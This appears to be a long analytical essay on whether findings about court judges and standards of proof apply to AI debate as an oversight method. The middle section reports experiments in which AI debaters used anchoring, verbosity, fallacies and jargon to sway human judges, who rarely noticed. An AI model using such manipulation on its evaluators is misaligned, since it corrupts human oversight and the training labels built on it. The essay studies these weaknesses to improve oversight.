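| A store guard wrestles a Black teenager to the floor on suspicion of shoplifting (39 judges) | Whether the boy turned out to have the missing game | 29% found racial discrimination when he had it, 64% when he did not |
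| An agency dismisses a Muslim employee, and the judges rank four claims by likelihood (99 judges) | Nothing | 85% ranked a combination of two claims at least as high as one of the claims alone |

Some of these results are weaker evidence of error than others. Whether a rent policy is fair has no correct answer, although the judges' preference for the version with the discount is odd, because that version started from a higher rent and cost the tenant $50 more however she paid. In the shoplifting case, Guthrie and colleagues concede that finding the game on the boy could reasonably affect how much a judge believes him.

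Many judges made a provable mistake in the dismissal case. The agency cannot be more likely to have both recruited a diverse workforce and discriminated against the employee than to have discriminated against her. But the 85% includes about 20 judges who ranked a combination as *equally* likely, which the rules of probability allow. Without them, the share who made the mistake is still about two thirds.

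The study is also a weaker test of specialisation than it first appears. Guthrie and colleagues used different vignettes at the two conferences, but every judge at a given conference got the same ones, whatever kinds of case they normally heard. The national group, which got the Sanchez and dismissal cases, included judges who dealt with tax, parking and building permits. Twenty-one of them belonged to panels that take all kinds of case. The results suggest that years spent on one subject don't make a judge a more careful reasoner in general. They are much weaker evidence on whether a judge who sets damages for discrimination every week would be influenced by a sum mentioned on television.

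### What a written case leaves out

These vignettes had no lawyers. In a real hearing, the company's lawyer would presumably have pointed out that an award on television was irrelevant. The judges were also answering a questionnaire at a conference, with nobody's money at stake and no colleagues to discuss the case with. Any of these differences could make judges look more error-prone than they are in court.

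Adding lawyers might also make things worse, since a lawyer can choose an anchor deliberately and keep repeating it. The other side may not be able to cancel it with its own figure. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie write on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that such counter-anchors do not work, because people tend to settle on one of the figures they have heard.

The most important gap for AI debate is that the vignettes include no opponent, so they cannot show whether an opponent protects people from these errors. Debate judges also usually choose between two answers, while the strongest vignette result concerns a sum of money. The vignettes therefore establish that trained people make these errors without an opponent, but they do not predict how often a debate judge would make them.

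### Manipulative rhetoric in AI debates

Liu and colleagues, who cite this work on court judges, ran a similar experiment but included an opponent. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI system argued that the culprit was guilty, and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side spoke three times, to set the scene, make its accusation and rebut the other side. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the story, and earned an extra $0.50 if they chose the side that accused the real culprit.

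In most of the debates, one side used one of four manipulations:

- Anchoring: it kept organising its argument around facts from its opening.
- Verbosity: it used far more words and detail than the argument needed.
- Fallacies: it relied on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon: it used legal or forensic language to sound authoritative.

For each story, the researchers wrote one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68 debates. They gave each manipulation to the truthful side as often as to the other, so they could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

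| Side using the manipulation | Debate judges | Share choosing the first speaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

To estimate the effect, Liu and colleagues modelled the chance of choosing the first speaker as σ(α + βX). Here σ turns any number into a probability, and X is 1 if the first speaker used a manipulation, −1 if the second speaker did and 0 if neither did. The average shift toward the manipulating side is then

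Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

With the estimates α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, the two probabilities are 69.3% and 52.0%, and half the difference is about 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual manipulations range from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, and there was no evidence that one manipulation worked better than another.

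The estimate of 8.6 points is based on the assumption that a manipulation helps both speakers equally. In the raw figures, however, second speakers who used a manipulation did about 21 points better than in the plain debates, while first speakers who used one did about 4 points worse. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so chance could explain much of this difference. But if the pattern is real, manipulation mostly helps the second speaker, which a single estimate can't show.

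Some design choices probably made the effect larger than it would be in a typical debate. Six AI models first judged every manipulated debate. Liu and colleagues kept only the debates that moved at least one model toward the manipulating side and none away from it, and they rewrote the others until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations that had already worked on at least one of the AI models. The result is a poor guide to ordinary debates, but it may be a better guide to debates between systems trained to win.

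The opponent also never got to answer the manipulation. To keep everything else constant, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulating side's accusation and rebuttal and left the other side's speeches as they were in the plain debate. The opponent could not point out that an argument rested on a false choice, or that the long words added nothing. Because debate relies on opponents to expose such tricks, the experiment shows that having an opponent is not enough protection, but it doesn't show how well an opponent who could respond would do.

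The verbosity comparison has a separate problem because the longer version included an extra supporting reason as well as more words. A debate judge who gives weight to that reason isn't obviously making a mistake.

Liu and colleagues' figures imply that debate judges were right only about 51% of the time in the plain debates, when guessing would give 50%. This is perhaps the most worrying result, though they do not emphasise it. Accuracy was almost the same in the manipulated debates, because the truthful side used the manipulations as often as the other side did. Manipulation would lower accuracy if lying systems used it more, which seems likely because they have less evidence to offer. Accuracy in the plain debates was low partly because the innocent suspect chosen for each story was the one earlier readers had most often thought guilty.

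### Who speaks first

Debate judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% versus 32%. If speaking order caused these gaps, it had a larger effect than all four manipulations.

However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the stories. The truthful side spoke first in every version of the quarterback and necklace debates, and second in every version of the briefcase and trophy debates. Liu and colleagues say that they avoided confounding by balancing the speaking order, but they balanced it only across the four stories, not within any of them. Among the participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. A strong advantage for the first speaker would produce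 this pattern, but so would the briefcase and trophy stories being harder.

In the plain debates, the AI models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the truthful side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. So the briefcase and trophy debates were not harder for the models. This is only weak evidence about people, who may still have found those debates harder.

A developer could easily settle the question by running each debate in both orders and showing the two versions to different people. Using both orders would also be a sensible precaution in actual use, because any advantage for the first speaker would then help each answer equally often. The precaution would make little difference if the true answer loses in both orders.

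### Experience and spotting the trick

Liu and colleagues asked the debate judges how much they had judged debates, how much they had taken part in them, and how familiar they were with detective puzzles and with the particular manipulation in their debate. Judges with more experience or familiarity, by any of these four measures, were no more accurate than the others. Those who knew detective puzzles well were less accurate than those who did not (42% against 58%), but the difference was barely significant and could easily be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. The researchers also recorded education but did not report whether it predicted accuracy.

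All of these measures are participants' own ratings, and someone who has judged a few school debates may rate their experience highly. The comparison is still useful alongside the court vignettes, where years on the bench made no detectable difference to anchoring. In both settings, general experience of judging was not a good way to pick people who resist irrelevant influences.

Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. The debate judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Like the Florida judges who thought the bat-and-ball puzzle was easy, they didn't realize they had made mistakes. Developers who give more weight to confident verdicts could therefore make their training signal worse.

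People also found it hard to tell when a debater was manipulating them. After giving a verdict, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported noticing some bias, but so did 49% of those who had read one without manipulation. Only 30% identified the side that used the manipulation, and 11% identified its type.

Those who identified the side using the trick were less likely to have chosen it (48%, against 63% of the others). Noticing a trick may help people resist it. But the question came after the verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Those who identified the side were no more accurate than the others (52% against 51%). The truthful side used the trick half the time, so marking a side down for its rhetoric was as likely to count against the truthful side as the lying one. Training debate judges to spot manipulation would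 be worthwhile only if the lying side manipulates more often, or if judges learn to ignore the rhetoric and still weigh the argument.

### Checklists and written reasons

In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie and colleagues discuss several ways to make court judges deliberate more, including more time, written opinions, training with feedback, and checklists.

They later tested written reasons as part of the Veronica Sanchez vignette. Earlier psychological research by Philip Tetlock had found that anchors have less influence on people who know they must explain their estimates publicly. Guthrie and colleagues therefore told about half of the administrative law judges that somebody would very likely review their award, and asked them to explain it. They told the others that a review was extremely unlikely. These were the median awards:

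| | TV award not stated | TV award of $415,300 stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation required | $7,500 | $50,000 |
| Explanation required | $5,000 | $37,500 |

The anchor multiplied the median award by about seven whether or not the judges had to give written reasons. Each group had only about 20 judges, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that written reasons remove the anchor's effect. The judges may have settled on a figure first and then found reasons for it.

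Liu and colleagues did not test this remedy in debates. About two thirds of their participants explained their verdicts, but the explanations were optional and came after the decision. A proper test would require a random subset of debate judges to write down their reasons before choosing a side.

Checklists have even less evidence to support them. Liu and colleagues suggest that debate judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding, but they did not test this. They write that such measures have made court judges' decisions more consistent with one another. Consistency is a reasonable goal for a court, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, since judges who follow the same bad checklist will make the same mistake.

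The detective debates show how hard it may be to write a good checklist. Participants who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, so "Look for physical evidence" seems like an obvious item to include. It would have been excellent advice in the necklace story, where the culprit's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet. In that story, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with only 4 of the other 16, many of whom focused on an innocent colonel's large pockets.

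In the quarterback story, the same advice might have done harm. People who cited physical evidence were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. The solution depended on a lie. The boy's mother claimed that he had left his lunch at home, but his friends had seen it in his locker. All nine people who based their verdict on a contradiction got the right answer. A checklist that helps with one question can mislead judges on another, and a developer may not know in advance which kind of question a debate will depend on.

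Court judges also don't always follow the aids they get. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on algorithms that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. They found judges frequently override these estimates, and the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Most of the evidence is American. An algorithm's estimate is different from a checklist, but a developer testing checklists should still find out whether debate judges use them.

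Feedback may be more promising. Administrative law judges often hear whether their agency accepted a decision, but debate researchers, who know the right answer, can tell a debate judge immediately whether the verdict was correct. Liu and colleagues gave every participant one practice debate with such feedback, so there was no comparison group to test whether it helped, and one round is probably too little to learn much from. Repeated practice with feedback also requires questions that somebody can already answer, and the skill may not carry over to harder ones.

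It may be easier to change what the debate judge sees than to change the judge. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie think that well-designed limits such as sentencing guidelines can contain the influence of irrelevant numbers, though they warn that these limits may create problems of their own. Kenton and colleagues' limit on the length of critiques worked similarly on a judging model that favoured long ones. A word limit requires no skill or self-awareness from a human debate judge, but it addresses only a weakness the developer already knows about.

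## Legitimacy and finality as aims of a trial

Almost any developer would welcome a word limit that made debate judges more accurate. Courts do not always adopt changes on that basis, because accuracy is only one of a trial's aims:

- Accuracy means that the verdict matches what happened.
- Legitimacy means that the losing side and the public accept the verdict.
- Finality means that the dispute ends, even if some doubt remains.

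Accuracy and finality can conflict. If an old map turns up ten years after two neighbours went to court over a strip of land, reopening the case might correct a mistake. But if courts always did this, nobody who won land in court could safely build on it. A debate that only produces a training label has much less need for legitimacy and finality. It doesn't matter whether the losing AI system accepts the result, and nobody has made plans that depend on the result being final. Legal scholars may therefore praise a fact-finder for behaviour that would make someone worse at judging debates.

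### Why courts want acceptable verdicts

The American law professor Charles Nesson argued in *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985) that courts favour verdicts the public can accept as statements about what happened, not just about the evidence. People who take a verdict to mean that a man stole a car learn that car thieves get punished, but if they take it to mean that the evidence against him was strong enough, they may learn only to leave less evidence. On this view, a court can have good reason to refuse a verdict that is probably correct if the public would see it as a bet on what happened.

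Acceptance also depends on how the court reaches its verdict. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker studied this in laboratory experiments reported in *Procedural Justice* (1975). According to Diamond and Zeisel's review of the book, the experiments compared the adversary trials of Britain and America with the inquisitorial procedures of continental Europe. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) describe the main finding: people rate some procedures as fairer than others whatever the outcome.

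*Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* reports an experiment in which one procedure seemed more accurate than another without being so. The researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe they were charged with wrongdoing that they knew they had not committed. Each student went through an adversary or a nonadversary procedure and then heard a verdict of innocent or guilty. Students saw the adversary procedure as fairer, and its verdicts as more accurate and less biased. But the researchers had assigned the verdicts as part of the experiment, so the adversary procedure was no more accurate.

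The popularity of adversary trials is therefore poor evidence that they find the truth. Thibaut and Walker themselves proposed in *A Theory of Procedure* (1978) that adversary procedures suit disputes about how to divide things fairly, while disputes about the truth call for a procedure that the decision-maker controls. Their proposal is hard to test against the AI experiments. Recent studies with human judges found that consultancy, in which the judge controls the questioning, worked less well than debate. But a consultant tries to persuade the judge, which a neutral investigator would not do.

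### The case for ending disputes

A prisoner convicted in a US state court can ask a federal court to review the case through a procedure called habeas corpus. Paul Bator's *Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners* (1963) is a classic argument for limiting these reviews. According to *Preclusion and Criminal Judgment*, Bator thought prisoners should not be able to relitigate claims that had already received a full and fair hearing.

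Part of his reasoning was that no procedure can guarantee the truth. If the mere possibility of a mistake justified another hearing, no case would ever close, because the second court might also be wrong. He also worried that judges would feel less responsible for their decisions if they expected someone else to make the final one.

The US Supreme Court took a different view the same year in *Fay v. Noia*, holding that ordinary ideas of finality had to give way when a prisoner's constitutional rights were at stake. In a paper for a 1988 colloquium, Graham Hughes described this as a disagreement between two models. Under the first, a prisoner with a plausible claim gets the case reopened. The second gives more weight to economy, speed and finality, because prisoners always have a motive to ask for another hearing.

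Bator's argument about endless doubt has less force for AI debates. A second trial is expensive and may be no more reliable than the first, but debates are cheap to repeat, and a developer can learn more from the results of ten than from the result of one. His worry about responsibility may still apply, since people who know that their verdict is one of twenty might take less care over it.

### Putting truth first

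The philosopher Larry Laudan held that a criminal trial should above all find out what happened. He called a verdict false if its factual premise was wrong, so acquitting a guilty person was an error even when the jury had followed every rule. On this view, anyone who defends a rule that produces more false verdicts has to say openly what other purpose the rule serves.

Someone who puts truth first can also reply to Nesson that people may accept verdicts mainly because they believe courts are trying to get the facts right. A court that refused verdicts that were probably correct to keep up appearances could lose that trust if the public found out. The fairness experiments suggest that acceptance does not depend only on accuracy, but do not show that courts could neglect accuracy for long without anyone noticing.

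In *Need verdicts come in pairs?*, Laudan (2010) also questioned offering only two verdicts. An acquittal may mean that the defendant is clearly innocent, or probably guilty but the proof fell short. A court can accept this ambiguity because the defendant goes free in both cases. A developer who records only the winner of each debate loses the same kind of information for no good reason.

### The gatecrasher

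In *The Probable and the Provable*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1977) invented a case that shows how much the aims of courts and debates can differ. Of the 1,000 people in the seats at a rodeo, only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular man paid or climbed over the fence. In a later version by Cohen, the organisers pick someone at random and sue him for the price of admission. The chance that he did not pay is 0.501.

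In an ordinary civil case, a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true, so it seems the organisers should win. Cohen found this "manifestly unjust". The organisers could use the same argument against everyone in the seats and collect 1,000 admission fees, even though 499 people had already paid.

Most writers on the case agree that the court should refuse, and real courts have reasoned similarly. Cohen quotes a Massachusetts judge who wrote in 1940 that an unidentified new car cannot be presumed coloured merely because coloured cars outnumber black ones. The judge wanted the evidence to produce actual belief. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* discusses a rule that denies a claimant compensation even when it is 80% certain that the defendant was responsible.

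There is less agreement about why courts should refuse. On Nesson's theory, they should refuse because the public could hardly see a verdict against the man as a statement about what he did. Cohen argued that a trial compares the strength of two cases, and that a head count gives the organisers no real case against this man in particular. Ronald Allen proposed that courts decide for whichever side tells the more plausible story, and argued that this reduces errors.

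Refusing does not make the court more accurate in the rodeo case, since it would make 499 mistakes by ruling against everyone in the seats and 501 by ruling for them. The difference is much larger in a hypothetical case of Nesson's, which Shaviro retells. Of 25 prisoners in a yard, 24 join in killing a guard and one hides in a shed. Nothing else distinguishes them, so a prisoner picked at random has a 96% chance of being guilty. Many people would still not want a jury to convict him, and Shaviro suggests that the starkly numerical evidence may be part of the reason.

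A training label does not have to be a verdict. The developer can record 0.501 for the man at the rodeo and 0.96 for the prisoner. One way to score a label is to take the squared difference between it and the truth, which is 1 if the person did it and 0 if not. The table shows the average penalty, where lower is better:

| Label | Rodeo | Prison yard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The probability itself | 0.250 | 0.038 |
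| 0.5, meaning "no idea" | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0, meaning "did not do it" | 0.501 | 0.960 |

If the developer records a refusal to rule against someone as a finding of innocence, the label gets the worst score in both cases. Recording the refusal as "no idea" loses almost no information in the rodeo case, because a probability of 0.501 is hardly more informative than a coin toss, but it loses a great deal in the prison yard case. Lawyers would praise a fact-finder for refusing to convict the prisoner, but that fact-finder would be a poor source of training labels.

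Refusal could still improve accuracy indirectly. Organisers who keep losing such cases have a reason to start issuing tickets, which would give courts better evidence. Similarly, if debate judges accept a bare statistic, AI systems may learn to stop there even when they could have found something more specific. But a debate judge can record the probability and ask the debaters for better evidence. The developer can also note how much evidence supports each label, so that 0.5 after a thorough debate can be told apart from 0.5 after a head count.

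### Repeating and scoring debates

Courts usually hold one trial per case, with one judge or jury. A developer can score judges on questions with known answers, and can also run another debate on the same question with new judges. If someone later finds that an answer was wrong, the developer can correct the label and retrain the system.

How much repetition helps depends on why judges make mistakes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues argue in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that random errors should cancel out over training, while systematic ones will not. If each judge is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of eleven judges will be right about 75% of the time. But in Liu and colleagues' detective debates, only 29% of the people who explained their verdict on the briefcase story chose the real culprit. A majority of eleven such judges would be right about 7% of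 the time.

Human panels did better in Carro and colleagues' experiments on scientific topics. The accuracy of their majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting votes by the judges' confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. Individual judges in the combined data were already right 61.3% of the time, so most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the voting.

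The developer can also discard uncertain verdicts, whereas a court has to decide the case in front of it. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. Confidence did not predict accuracy in the detective debates, so a developer should check that it does on their own questions before filtering by it.

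Debate judges also don't have to agree with each other. American criminal juries must be unanimous, which presumably makes their verdicts easier to accept. But when Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% before the discussion to 44.0% after it. In panels where most members started with a correct general belief about the topic, it fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Human judges who discussed the debate without having to agree were about as accurate afterward (62.2%) as before (63.0%).

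Adding more judges is especially unhelpful if they all make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of a panel's error:

variance = *ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*

Here *K* is the number of judges, *ε* is each judge's error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. *K* judges are then equivalent to *K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. On one benchmark, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for panels made up of a single Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, seven judges are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones. Mixing models may not help much either. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten panels of three different models beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points.

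When answers are known, researchers can also see which kinds of mistake judges make. In 14 of the 20 sets of verdicts reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, at least 70% of the judging models' errors came from endorsing a wrong answer. Courts cannot use reversal rates to measure how often they accept false claims in this way. But as Buhl and colleagues point out, judges who do well on questions with known answers, such as those in mathematics, may not do as well on questions whose answers nobody can check.

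### Decisions that a developer cannot reverse

Some debates will be used to make decisions as well as to produce labels. Suppose a company uses a debate to decide whether to publish the weights of a new AI system, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot take them back. Correcting the label and retraining would improve the next system but would not change the copies people already have.

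Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument for debate to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage before the developer retrains the system. They say the argument fails where even a few errors could be very harmful. For such decisions, acceptance and finality matter in AI debates as they do in court, and some of the court findings become relevant again.

Bator's case for finality is one of them. Repeating a debate before acting is still useful, but a developer who wants to publish has a motive to keep repeating it until one goes their way. Suppose each debate has an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. A developer who can stop at the first favourable result has a 67% chance of getting one within five debates. Buhl and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for checking research by an AI agent: use a paper only if it passes every one of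 a set number of debates. Under that rule, five debates would clear the dangerous system only 0.03% of the time, though the figure would be much higher if the judges shared a blind spot.

The developer should therefore fix the number of debates and the rule for combining them in advance. But a decision to publish need not be as final as a decision not to publish. New evidence of danger should be grounds for reopening a decision to publish for as long as the company can still hold the weights back.

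The research on perceived fairness is also relevant as evidence of whether people will accept a decision. It fits imperfectly, because the students in the 111-person experiment were parties to the dispute, whereas the people who have to live with the outcome of an AI debate are outsiders and the parties are the two systems. Studies of people who only watched a trial would be a closer match. Lind and colleagues found that having a say seems to make a procedure feel fair partly because it affects whether people trust the other side's intentions and feel recognized. A company might therefore gain more acceptance by letting outsiders question the debaters than by publishing a transcript, but someone would need to test this.

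Acceptance can also be dangerous. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword". A debate that looks fair could persuade the public to accept the release of a dangerous system. As the experiment with the innocent students suggests, a procedure can raise people's confidence in a verdict without making it more likely to be right.

No sensible company would publish the weights just because a debate ended with a 0.501 probability that they were safe. This may resemble the refusal to rule against the man at the rodeo, but the company's reason is that a mistake would do so much harm. It should therefore demand a higher probability before acting, but still record the 0.501.

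## Burdens and standards of proof

How sure a company should be before it acts on a debate depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Courts handle the same problem with two rules that lawyers often call by one name. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The standard of proof determines how sure the fact-finder must be before deciding for the side that bears the burden.

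In American trials the burden of proof usually falls on the prosecutor or the person suing, and the standard depends on the kind of case. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Most civil claims need only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Some more serious civil decisions, such as committing someone to hospital against their will, require clear and convincing evidence, a standard between the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* illustrates the difference with the O. J. Simpson trials. A jury acquitted Simpson of murder in 1995, but he then lost a civil suit over the killing. His accusers bore the burden both times, but the civil standard was lower.

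### The threshold formula

Suppose a fact-finder thinks a defendant is guilty with probability *p*. Convicting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive, here a wrongful conviction. Acquitting has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a false negative, a wrongful acquittal. Convicting is the cheaper choice when *p* is above

*p*\* = C(false positive) / (C(false positive) + C(false negative))

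If a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal are equally bad, *p*\* is 0.5. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If, on that ratio, a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, *p*\* is 10/11, or about 0.91.

The threshold *p*\* depends only on the ratio between the harm of a wrongful conviction and the harm of a wrongful acquittal, so multiplying both by 100 leaves it unchanged. Lawyers often justify the criminal standard by the high stakes, but Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse too.

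According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on how the probabilities of guilt are spread across defendants, so a threshold of 0.91 does not guarantee a ratio of ten to one. The encyclopedia also gives 0.5 as the threshold with the fewest expected mistakes, whatever the spread. A court with a stricter standard accepts more mistakes in total to avoid the ones it considers worse.

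The evidence needed to reach *p*\* also depends on how likely guilt was beforehand. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, measures the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence would appear if the claim were true divided by how often it would appear if the claim were false. Evidence that turns up in 1 in 100 guilty cases and 1 in 1,000 innocent ones has a ratio of 10. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of guilt after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A fact-finder who wants odds of ten to one needs a ratio of 10 if half of all defendants are guilty, but only 2.5 if 80% are. Two people who apply the same standard to the same evidence can therefore disagree if they start with different assumptions about how likely guilt is.

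### What the standards mean to judges and jurors

American courts state these standards in words. Around 1970, Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked people to turn them into numbers, and *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971) gives the question they put to judges. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reviews their results and those of a 1982 survey by C. M. A. McCauliff, and adds a survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts. These were the average answers:

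| Group | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Preponderance of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges, around 1970 | 89% | 61% |
| Jurors, around 1970 | 79% | 73% |
| Students, around 1970 | 89% | 73% |
| Federal judges, 1982 | 90% | 56% |
| Judges, 2007–2012 | 90% | 54% |

The judges' averages for reasonable doubt are stable and close to the 91% that Blackstone's ratio implies, but individual judges differ widely. About a third of those in the early survey answered 100%, which taken literally would rule out almost any conviction, and another third answered 80%. When Judge Jack Weinstein polled the ten judges of his federal court in New York, their answers ranged from 76% to 95%. Under the threshold formula, a judge who answers 76% treats a wrongful conviction as about three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and one who answers 95% treats it as 19 times as bad.

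The jurors barely distinguished the two standards, but the sample was only 69 people from one Illinois county. In a later study by Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick, 480 adults eligible for jury service put the prosecution's burden of proof at just 61%. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) argue that one defendant may be convicted and another acquitted on identical facts because their fact-finders understood "reasonable doubt" differently. Michael Conklin found that jurors also raise the standard for defendants they sympathise with and lower it for those they don't.

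Giving people a number seems to control the standard of proof they apply better than giving them a definition. Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton found that rewording the legal definition made no difference to students' verdicts in mock trials, but that students acquitted more often when told to require a higher level of certainty (51%, 71% or 91%). Another experiment, with 645 students, did find an effect of wording, but a developer who wants debate judges to apply a particular standard should still give them a number. The 556 people in one survey took even "very likely", which the UN's climate panel reserves for probabilities above 90%, to mean somewhere between 65% and 75%.

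### Telling true from false

Someone who rarely convicts may be bad at recognising guilt, or may recognise it well and demand a lot of proof. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each case gives the fact-finder an impression of how strong the evidence is. Kaplow draws these impressions as two overlapping bell curves, one for true claims and one for false claims, which seem weaker on average. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is called *d′* and measures discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The threshold is the strength of evidence above which the fact-finder accepts a claim, and moving it changes the verdicts without changing *d′*.

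Two hypothetical fact-finders each have a *d′* of 1 and decide 1,000 cases, half of them true claims. False claims give impressions centred on 0 and true claims give impressions centred on 1. The neutral fact-finder says yes to any impression above 0.5, where the two distributions of impressions cross. The strict one treats a wrong yes as ten times as bad as a wrong no, and so needs a likelihood ratio of 10 to say yes. At an impression of *x* the ratio is *e*^(*x* − 0.5), which reaches 10 when *x* is about 2.8.

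| | Neutral threshold | Ten-to-one threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True claims accepted, out of 500 | 346 | 18 |
| False claims accepted, out of 500 | 154 | 1 |
| Correct verdicts | 69% | 52% |
| Total cost, if a wrong yes costs 10 and a wrong no costs 1 | about 1,700 | about 495 |

The strict fact-finder is right barely more often than a coin toss, even though it tells true claims from false ones as well as the neutral one does and causes much less harm by the court's own measure. It makes nearly 400 wrongful rejections for each wrongful acceptance, so the ratio of mistakes can be very different from the ratio of the harms they cause. Greater skill may not show up in accuracy either. A strict fact-finder with a *d′* of 1.5 would be right about 60% of the time, which is still less often than the neutral one with a *d′* of 1.

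When experts and lay people reach different verdicts, they may be applying different thresholds of proof. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, a partial replication of a classic American study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, compared juries' verdicts with those the trial judges would have given. Judges tended to convict more often than juries when the evidence was of middling strength. A difference in thresholds would show most in these cases, because very strong or very weak evidence would fall well above or below anyone's threshold.

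The surveys point the other way, however. Judges said they would need to be 89% sure of guilt to convict, while jurors said 79%. People may not vote according to the numbers they give. Judges may also start out with a higher estimate of how many defendants are guilty, or discussion may make juries more cautious. Nobody knew which defendants were guilty, so the comparison cannot establish that judges are better at telling the guilty from the innocent.

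For AI debate, a court finding about discrimination may transfer if it meets the other conditions for transfer. The share of correct verdicts under a burden of proof does not transfer, because it mixes discrimination with a threshold that debate judges don't share. Researchers can sometimes separate them afterwards. Suppose mock jurors convict 30% of guilty defendants and 5% of innocent ones. If *z* converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve, then

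*d′* = *z*(0.30) − *z*(0.05) = −0.52 + 1.64 = 1.12

If half the defendants are guilty, these jurors are right 62.5% of the time, but they would be right about 71% of the time at a neutral threshold. This conversion works only if the bell curves are a fair approximation and a strict instruction changes only the threshold, not how carefully people weigh the evidence. It cannot be done for a study that reports only the overall share of correct verdicts.

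### When the standard changes behaviour

The threshold formula takes the cases as given. Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, objects that the standard of proof also affects what people do before any trial. A lower standard deters more people from harmful acts, because they expect to lose in court. It also discourages useful acts by people who fear being wrongly held liable, such as doctors who turn away high-risk patients. On his account, the best standard depends on how many acts of each kind it would prevent and how much harm or good those acts would do. These quantities have almost nothing to do with how likely a particular defendant is to be liable.

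A stricter standard of proof can produce more wrongful convictions if it weakens deterrence and so leads to more crimes. Suppose every crime leads to the trial of one innocent suspect. If there are 1,000 crimes and courts convict 2% of these suspects, 20 innocent people are convicted. If a stricter standard cuts the rate to 1% but the number of crimes rises to 2,500, 25 innocent people are convicted.

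*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* similarly argues that the standard of proof in common-law countries, such as Britain and America, does not minimise expected error but may give people the best incentives to behave well. If so, it would be a mistake to copy a court's standard on the assumption that courts chose it for accuracy. Kaplow concedes that the quantities his own approach requires are hard to measure.

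His objection applies to AI debate in a different form. The standard of proof affects AI systems through training, which shapes how they answer, rather than through a decision about whether to commit a crime. If debate judges accept an ambitious answer only when they are 91% sure of it, systems may learn to give safe, uninformative answers, like the doctor who avoids difficult patients.

### Debates that cannot settle the question

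The basic debate game has no burden of proof. Both systems play by the same rules for the same reward, and neither answer wins by default. A debate judge may still lean one way, as participants in the detective debates may have leaned toward the first speaker. Irving and colleagues suggest komi as one remedy, after the 6.5 points that the second player in Go receives to make up for moving second. Unlike a burden of proof, which deliberately gives one side an advantage, komi is meant to cancel an unintended one.

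A debater can win without meeting a standard of proof. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that even the civil standard is a ratio between two probabilities rather than a fixed threshold of 0.5. A debate judge choosing between two answers makes this kind of comparison. If the judge gives Alice's answer a probability of 0.4, Bob's 0.2, and the possibility that both are wrong 0.4, Alice wins by two to one even though her answer is probably false, so a developer would be wrong to record it as true on the basis of the verdict.

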